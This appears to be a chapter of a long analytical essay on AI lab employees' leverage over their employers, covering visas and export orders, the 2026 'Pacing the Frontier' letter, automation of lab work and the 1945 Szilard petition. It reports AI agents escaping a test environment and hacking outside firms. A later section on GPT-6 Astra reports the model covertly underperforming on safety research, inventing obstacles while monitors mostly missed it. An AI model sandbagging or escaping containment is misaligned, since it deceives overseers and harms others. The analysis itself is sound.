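No leading lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals but gives no number. The best available figures cover the wider field and measure different things. Several come from *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). The only figure specific to Anthropic, its number of approvals for H-1B skilled-worker visas, appears in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026).

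| Group | Measure | Figure | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US-based AI researchers | Born or educated abroad | about 70% | July 2023 | Just Security, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Elite AI researchers | First degree from outside the US | about 72% | Cited November 2025 | Kraus |
| Authors at leading AI conferences | First degree from China | 38%, up from 29% five years earlier | 2024 | Just Security, from MacroPolo |
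| College-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley | Born abroad | about 70% | Cited November 2025 | Kraus |
| Anthropic employees | Approved for H-1B visas | 219 people | Fiscal years 2021 to 2026 | Rahman |

None of these figures measures the share of researchers an export order would affect. People born abroad include naturalized citizens and green card holders, and people educated abroad include Americans. The H-1B count leaves out employees on other visas and may include people who have since left the company or become permanent residents.

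In a hypothetical group of 100 leading researchers, 70 were born or educated abroad. If 25 of the 70 are US citizens, 20 have green cards and 25 are on visas, an export order would shut out the 25 visa holders. A classified contract would also exclude the green card holders, for a total of 45. If instead 10 are citizens, 10 have green cards and 50 are on visas, the order would shut out 50 people and the contract would exclude 60. The published figures are consistent with both breakdowns.

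### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's Chinese staff

In March 2026, during the lawsuits over Anthropic's blacklisting, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said in a written declaration to the court that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, and that this increased the risk of relying on the company. He cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Michael acknowledged that other American labs also employ Chinese researchers, but said those labs' security assurances and their leaders' conduct made the risk smaller.

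The comparison with other labs weakens his argument. If rivals with similar staffs are acceptable because officials trust their executives, the complaint is mostly about Anthropic's executives. Anthropic also has a strong record of opposing the Chinese government's interests. It stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, and it has repeatedly warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek copy American models by distillation. A hostile employee could still steal from a company with those policies, so the record doesn't prove that its internal security is good. But it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is more careless about China than its competitors.

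Another part of the government, the Commerce Department, later reached a more favorable conclusion. When Lutnick restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 on June 26, he wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted and found appropriate safeguards in place. The passage Axios quoted covers all of Anthropic's foreign national employees and makes no exception for Chinese citizens.

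Neither court appears to have relied on Michael's point about Chinese staff. Judge Lin used Michael's earlier memo to assess the designation, because courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. The D.C. Circuit's majority ruled for the Pentagon on other grounds.

### Espionage against the loss of talent

The risk of espionage is real. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while building ties to companies in China. An employee who can copy a frontier model's weights could do far more damage, since whoever received them could run the model without paying to train it. A government can also put pressure on a loyal researcher by threatening their relatives.

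Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets but thinks labs can deal with this through better cybersecurity and vetting. He adds that China is already close behind the United States and so has limited room to gain from copying. This second argument is not very convincing, because a country six months behind would still benefit a great deal from stealing the leading model, and would benefit more if the gap widened.

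The better argument against exclusion is that it can send knowledge to the country it is meant to keep it from. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go back to China, Fortune reported. A researcher who returned would take years of experience with them, which no export rule can remove. That would turn a possible leak into a certain one, and the United States would also lose the researcher's work.

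Other countries are trying to attract these people. China recruits through a program called Qiming and has introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers, and Britain has a £54 million fund to recruit researchers. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in the United States. If a proposed four-year limit on student visas had been in force, 18% said they would "definitely" not have come and another 31% said they would "probably" not have. People often exaggerate how strongly they would react to a policy, and the survey asked about student visas, not access to models. But even if only the "definite" group stayed away, the United States would lose nearly one in five of these students.

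Graduated vetting is a reasonable response to both concerns. Few employees need access to a model's weights, and a lab can check those few closely, regardless of nationality. Citizenship is a poor substitute for such checks, because a US citizen with large debts can also sell secrets. Vetting will miss some people, though, and officials who think a single theft could shift the military balance may not accept that risk.

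### How this changes staff leverage

The labs' dependence on foreign researchers has already limited what the government could get them to accept. Before June, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. According to Just Security, The Information reported that industry objections kept the idea out of the AI executive order President Trump issued on June 2. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The employees did not have to protest, because executives at every lab could see how such a rule would hurt their companies.

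Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic did much the same thing to a single company. A lab on its own is in a weaker position, since its rivals may gain from its trouble. The threat also changes the leverage condition. The risk of losing employees is a reason to refuse a contract they might quit over, but it becomes a reason to sign if the government might lock employees out when the lab refuses.

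In the invented example of a contract worth $200 million, staff objections would have cost the lab $250 million, so refusing left it $50 million better off. If 100 of its researchers are foreign persons and losing each one's work would cost $4 million, losing all of them would cost $400 million. The lab would then sign if managers saw more than a one-in-eight chance that refusing would get those researchers locked out, because the expected loss would exceed $50 million. A lockout of a few weeks would cost less, since the researchers would still be there when it ended, but managers can't know how long it will last. Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and in his second he reserved the right to change the terms again.

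Immigration rules also make foreign employees' own threats to resign less credible. A worker on an H-1B visa who resigns currently has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country, and Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending this grace period. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* that the administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee on some H-1B petitions, on top of a $100,000 fee that courts have blocked. A rival lab would pay that for a star researcher, but might not for an ordinary engineer who has just quit over a defense contract.

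Anthropic told investors in October that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing also mentions unfavorable treatment over security clearances, but describes no case involving an employee. Companies list many unlikely risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but after the June export order, foreign employees had some reason to worry that a dispute between their employer and the government could affect their right to stay in the country.

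Foreign staff can also object to a lab's own position on their country. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had studied in China before working on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. (A different researcher with the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent around then.) In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly its description of China as an adversary, and the rest mostly to internal matters. Yao thought most people at the company would disagree with that description.

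Yao's departure did not change Anthropic's policy, and one resignation is weak evidence of what other Chinese researchers there think. But his reason for leaving complicates Michael's complaint. The Pentagon considered Anthropic a greater risk partly because of its Chinese employees, and at least one of them, Yao, had left partly because he thought the company was too hostile to China. If a lab takes a harder public line on China to reassure the government, it may lose more people like Yao, who took his knowledge of Claude to a competitor.

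## The 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development, and the automation of lab work

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI labs published a letter asking the US government to help make a slowdown in AI development possible. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, whereas those who signed earlier letters against Project Maven, OpenAI's board and the Pentagon contracts were all opposing someone with power over their company. The signers of the 2026 letter worried that models would soon do most AI research themselves, which would also weaken employees' threat to leave.

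### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It said that society might need to buy time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Its signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

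The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign the same text even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. People who wanted more also criticized the choice. Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from AI, called the wording too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

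Appealing to the government avoided a weakness in the February letter "We Will Not Be Divided". Its signers wanted Google and OpenAI to hold out together against the Pentagon, so each company would have had to trust the other. A government can bind every lab in its country at once. It can also protect them from antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, mentioned this problem.

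### Who signed

Two nonprofits organized the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz reprints a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of July 28, which takes the number of employees at each lab from LinkedIn.

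| Lab | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are approximate, because LinkedIn relies on what people write in their profiles and the signers listed under Google may not all work at DeepMind. Another 62 signers worked at Meta, according to a saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave a total of 1,324 signers.

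The signers were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin, who had publicly criticized OpenAI's Pentagon contract in February, signed alongside OpenAI executives. Sofia Liguori, who would leave DeepMind in October over military work, also signed.

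OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

### What the government did

A week later, the White House met the major AI companies and agreed with them on a voluntary framework for reviewing models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing self-regulation. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

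The signers got very little of the international effort they had asked for. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), though the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither the August framework nor the accord gives anyone a way to slow the whole industry.

Officials also had a more urgent reason to act than the letter. A week earlier, on July 21, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

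### Whether the letter moved Amodei

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days.

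The essay's title echoes the letter's, and Amodei links to the letter when introducing the plan. But he gives two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as models increasingly helped build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. The letter's signers had not asked for evaluators inside the labs, the one step Anthropic took on its own.

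Anthropic's leaders had also reached much of this position before the letter was written, so an executive who signed it was not giving in to it. Axios reported that on June 4 the company became the first frontier lab to publicly urge the creation of a mechanism for pausing AI development worldwide. That month Amodei also complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

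The case that a resignation influenced the timing is slightly better. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter in July, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). That work put him closer to the core of the business than most of the safety researchers who have quit labs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning.

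Amodei's essay came out four days later. A *New York Times* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), noted how close together the two events were. But Amodei may have been working on a 3,800-word plan for weeks, and others were also arguing for pacing AI development. On September 4, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written by September 6 that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. The timing is consistent with Coxon's resignation having led Amodei to publish sooner, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

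In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. One proposed speed limit would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei presents the plan as a continuation of the September essay, so any influence the letter had on it was indirect.

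Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

### A petition the boss signs

In April, Google signed its classified contract on the same day its researchers asked it not to, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* almost at once. In terms of the leverage condition, they had little to lose by agreeing. They gave up no contract and risked no penalty, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would let each lab keep its position relative to the others. The signers did not threaten to resign and had no reason to. The letter's quick success is therefore not evidence of staff leverage.

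A petition that leaders support can still show people what others think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favored slowing down, but assumed that rivals would never consider it, could now see that the rivals' chief scientists had signed. Employees can also quote the letter to executives who signed it, but this gives them only a little leverage because the executives promised nothing about their own companies.

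The numbers also help in judging other protests. About 24% of the letter's first 1,134 signers withheld their names, compared with about half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", as one would expect if people feel safer signing something their employer likes. Yet fewer than one in ten Anthropic employees signed, even though their chief executive had. Many people never sign petitions, even ones they agree with, so the half a percent of Google's workforce that signed against classified work in April may understate how many employees objected, though it is a fair sign of how few were willing to act.

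### How much of the work models do

In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. By September, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

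These figures are compatible with engineers still writing code. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much code, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times what each engineer contributed in 2024. Claude's share would have to reach about 98% before the remainder fell to the 2024 level. According to the filing, however, engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line.

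Anthropic published a more relevant figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. But it is meant to measure who leads the work, which is the job employees would still have if models did everything else.

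Nobody knows how much automating lab work will speed up AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that rapid progress toward fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that its effect on capabilities and severe risks is less clear.

The labs have kept growing while they automate. OpenAI had 770 employees when its staff revolted in November 2023 and about 4,500 in early 2026. LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 in July, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. In August, Anthropic was recruiting a team to design AI chips, Nolan reported. Automation does not have to reduce hiring, because a lab may want more engineers when each of them can get more done. Total headcount is also a poor measure of how many people train models, since the labs also employ recruiters and account executives, some of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier*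 alongside researchers.

### Fewer people to lose

Automation has therefore not yet shrunk the labs' workforces, but it could still make it harder for employees to stop a project by leaving, because each project would need fewer of them. The classified contract in the opening example needed 20 engineers from a pool of 25 with clearances, so six refusals were enough to block it. If models did most of the engineering and the contract needed only five people, blocking it would take 21 refusals. The lab could let everyone with doubts decline and still have plenty of volunteers.

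Leverage might instead concentrate in the few people who direct the models. In the other opening example, managers expected 40 of 400 protesting employees to quit. Suppose that after automation, 80 people direct all the work those 400 used to do. If one in ten quits, the lab loses eight people. The table shows three possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| | People doing the work | Expected leavers | Cost of each | Total |
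|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 400 | 40 | $4 million | $160 million |
| After, if nobody can cover for a leaver | 80 | 8 | $20 million | $160 million |
| After, if colleagues and models can cover | 80 | 8 | $2 million | $16 million |

In the second row, the group has as much leverage as before, and each member has five times as much. Eighty people can also organize more easily than 400, but managers can pay them off more cheaply. If each objector would stay for an extra $3 million, keeping all of them would cost $120 million before automation and $24 million after it. Some people can't be bought, as Daniel Kokotajlo showed when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But a lab that needs only 80 people can also choose ones who don't object.

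In the third row, staff have lost nine tenths of their leverage. Whether a lab reaches that point depends on how well models can direct research as well as write code. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, that shift has started and is moving fast. For now, a researcher who knows how a training run works and how to manage the agents working on it may be harder to replace than ever. That will probably be temporary, because as models get better at leading research, it becomes easier for someone else to take over the researcher's work.

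Recruitment would matter less too. In the November essay, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after hearing this from a few candidates, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in saying so and gives no examples, but labs do compete hard for researchers. If labs come to need far fewer recruits, they will worry less about why a candidate chose a rival.

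Employees who work mainly through a model also depend on access to it. The June export order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from a tool that was writing most of the company's code. An employer could also revoke access for an engineer it distrusted without firing them.

Automation could also leave fewer potential whistleblowers, because fewer people will see how a lab trains a model if agents do most of the work. The think tank IFP recommends that Congress legislate on whistleblower protections and incident reporting for automated AI research. Whistleblower protections would help the remaining employees speak up, but they can't make up for the loss of other witnesses.

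### GPT-6 Astra and the idea of an objecting model

If models take over employees' work, they might conceivably raise some of the same objections. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported something a little like this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

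The drop in performance was associated with what OpenAI described as the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, were unpleasant out of context, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

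The experiment shows that a model can do worse work depending on what it is told the work is for. This is closer to an employee's neglect than to exit or voice. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, so a lab could lose a good deal of work this way before finding out why.

But Astra's behavior was no substitute for an employee's objection. An objection limits a lab because managers hear it and have to weigh the consequences of ignoring it, whereas Astra did poor work without explaining why. The poor work also held back safety research, which most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would want to speed up. The tests did not involve a military contract or a dispute with executives, and although the drop was associated with ethical doubts, that does not establish that the doubts caused it.

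A model that refused openly would be more like an objector. The Pentagon worried about refusals by Claude, and a lab could deliberately train a model to refuse so that a red line outlasted the employees who had argued for it. But the lab can also train those refusals out, so the limit would last only as long as the people in charge wanted it to. A model cannot take a job at a rival or claim whistleblower protection for reporting its developer to a regulator, and every copy of it changes when the developer changes its training. Google has already agreed to adjust its models' safety settings at the Pentagon's request, and one willing engineer would be enough to make the change.

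## The atomic scientists' petition of 1945

In the summer of 1945, some scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb tried to stop the US government from dropping it on a Japanese city without warning. Unlike employees of Google or OpenAI, they worked on a government program so secret that they could not tell the public what they objected to. President Truman never saw their main petition. Historians can trace where it went because officials kept it in a secret file with their own letters and memos about it.

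### Clearing foreign scientists

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the bomb, and relied heavily on scientists from abroad. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, came from Germany, Enrico Fermi from Italy, and Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller from Hungary. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had drafted the 1939 letter about atomic weapons that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt.

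Some of these people would have trouble getting a security clearance today. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, refused to take British or American citizenship. According to *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves admitted him to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after the head of the British team intervened and Groves interviewed him. Groves was stricter with a group of French scientists, whom he kept in Canada without access to American data.

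In a November 1946 letter that Wellerstein reprints, Groves admitted he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", generally because the project needed what they knew. With a civilian agency taking over, he saw no reason to keep them. Their scarce skills had protected them from the security rules only until they finished the bomb.

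### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to go home. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could disprove much of it from the dates. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

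The biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British also pushed Rotblat out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists wanted to return to Paris, where their old boss was a Communist. The British could simplify relations with Groves by removing everyone who wasn't British from their team. Rotblat could have wanted to leave for moral reasons even if his superiors were glad to see him go.

Whatever his reasons, Joseph Rotblat's departure put no pressure on the Manhattan Project, because his colleagues did not know that it was a protest. He did not make the story public until 1985. OpenAI's exit agreements also kept people who left from explaining themselves, but those who refused to sign risked losing their stock, while Rotblat risked being accused of spying.

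Rotblat later asked why others with the same fear of Germany had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

### The Franck Report

Organized dissent began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had shown that a chain reaction could work and how to produce plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the most urgent work then moved elsewhere, so Chicago's scientists had more time for second thoughts.

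On June 11, 1945, seven of the scientists, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, completed a secret report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because other countries already knew the basic science. It said that building more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe either, because a surprise attack could still destroy its crowded cities. It concluded that only international control could prevent nuclear war, and that other countries would not trust a government that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then use it on Japan if the UN and the American public approved.

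They also argued that if international control was hopeless, a surprise attack was an even worse idea, because it would start the arms race early, when the United States would gain more from extending its lead first. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though spies at Los Alamos had helped it.

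The report came too late to influence the main recommendation. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had discussed a demonstration on May 31. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee's members feared that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of a surprise attack. On June 6, Stimson told Truman that the committee favored an attack without warning.

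The committee's four scientific advisers were Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They told Stimson that their colleagues disagreed with one another, but that they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee confirmed its decision on June 21.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. The first version of his petition, in early July, opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it after colleagues objected. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". Szilard and the other signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities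 before deciding.

About 70 people in Chicago signed the petition. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counts roughly 152 signatures on three versions, including 67 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project produced material for the bomb. Gest was one of the Oak Ridge signers. Their version went further by asking the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction.

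At Los Alamos, Teller was supposed to collect signatures but decided not to. He wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of collecting signatures by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who doubted that the two ever disagreed.

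Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, also had its scientists polled in July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Hold a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
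| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on both sides later cited these results as support. Kenneth Nichols, the colonel under Groves who handled the petition, added the first two rows and wrote that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding the third row gives 87% who accepted some military use. But the second and third rows add up to 72% who wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender first.

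The poll's most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was vague. It could have meant bombing an empty bay or a naval base. The poll therefore can't show how many scientists would have opposed bombing Hiroshima, but only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did.

The poll also allows a rough estimate of the share of staff who signed the petition. Daniels wrote that about two thirds of the eligible academic staff had voted, which implies that about 225 were eligible. Seventy signers would be 31% of them, compared with the roughly 6% of Google's employees who signed against Project Maven. The real share was lower, because at least one signer worked at a laboratory that the poll left out.

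### Why Truman did not see it

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on July 25. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file.

Szilard had asked that the envelope be opened only by the person authorized to open the president's mail. When Gest found it in the National Archives, it was torn open and had no official receipt markings.

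Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", but he also told Groves that, taken together, they generally supported the existing plans. In a May 1946 memo, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained why the papers had gone no further. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the committee's scientific advisers, and that Truman was out of the country. The second reason is weak because the government had chosen those advisers and they disagreed with the petitioners.

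Truman might well have ignored the petition anyway. He later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes a continuing dispute among historians over whether Truman made a real decision to use the bomb, as Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz argue, or merely decided not to override existing plans, as Robert Norris thinks. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected to change the outcome and had wanted the scientists to go on record.

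Objectors with better access also failed to change the plan. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and wrote in late June that Japan should get a preliminary warning.

### Why the scientists had so little leverage

The Chicago scientists had little work left to withhold. The final petition is dated July 17, the day after Los Alamos tested the first bomb. If every signer had resigned that week, the government would still have had its weapon. In terms of the leverage condition, the signers could do almost no harm to the government by delaying work, while officials thought the bomb could end a war. Scientists at Los Alamos could have caused more trouble a year earlier, but they were racing to finish and few wanted to stop.

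Groves also relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information the job required. Many people on the project did not know that they were making a bomb, so they could hardly object to its use. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) argues that this left few people at any site who knew enough to consider signing. According to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard told a Senate committee after the war that compartmentalization had also delayed the project by 18 months, though he was not a neutral witness.

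Groves's officers banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, they stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, they listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*.

Secrecy law made it dangerous to go around them. The Franck Report carried a warning that giving it to an unauthorized person was a crime under the Espionage Act. Groves had Szilard watched, and in July 1945 he sought evidence against him by asking Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had discussed with him two years earlier (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, Groves and Lindemann, 1945). Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

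When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified again. An officer told Szilard this was probably because readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

Many scientists also thought that loyalty in wartime meant finishing the job. The physicist Hans Bethe testified in 1954 that they had started thinking about the moral implications only after the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft in 2023, but Manhattan Project scientists who objected had no rival employer to go to, so quitting meant giving up the work altogether.

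The signers had reason to fear for their careers as well. Twenty of the 70 in Chicago were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists do not prove it. Few signers continued in weapons work; many could not get a clearance, and others did not want one.

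### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer had discouraged the petition, but he later lost his security clearance after disagreeing with the government. Groves had picked him to run Los Alamos despite his Communist associations. In 1949 he chaired a group of scientific advisers who opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, suspended his clearance in December 1953.

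After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a review board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, although all three members considered him loyal. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one against him, saying that its reasons were his character and associations, not his opinions. It had some evidence, because Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943. But Groves's officers had known about his politics during the war. John Lansdale, the project's security chief, testified at the hearing that they had opened Oppenheimer's mail. The government tolerated the risk when it needed him to build the atomic bomb, but stopped tolerating it after he advised against developing the hydrogen bomb.

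Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer see the secrets he was supposed to advise on. He died in 1967. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm canceled the decision against him, finding that the Atomic Energy Commission had used an unfair process and broken its own rules.

### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists had more success once the bomb was public. In late 1945 and 1946, while Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy, many scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role. Szilard helped lead the campaign. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, had it declassified to show that scientists had foreseen the political problems.

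Officials cut several passages first, including some that were purely political. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered one sentence that a censor had inked out, in which the scientists feared that a surprise attack would make other countries see the United States as another Germany.

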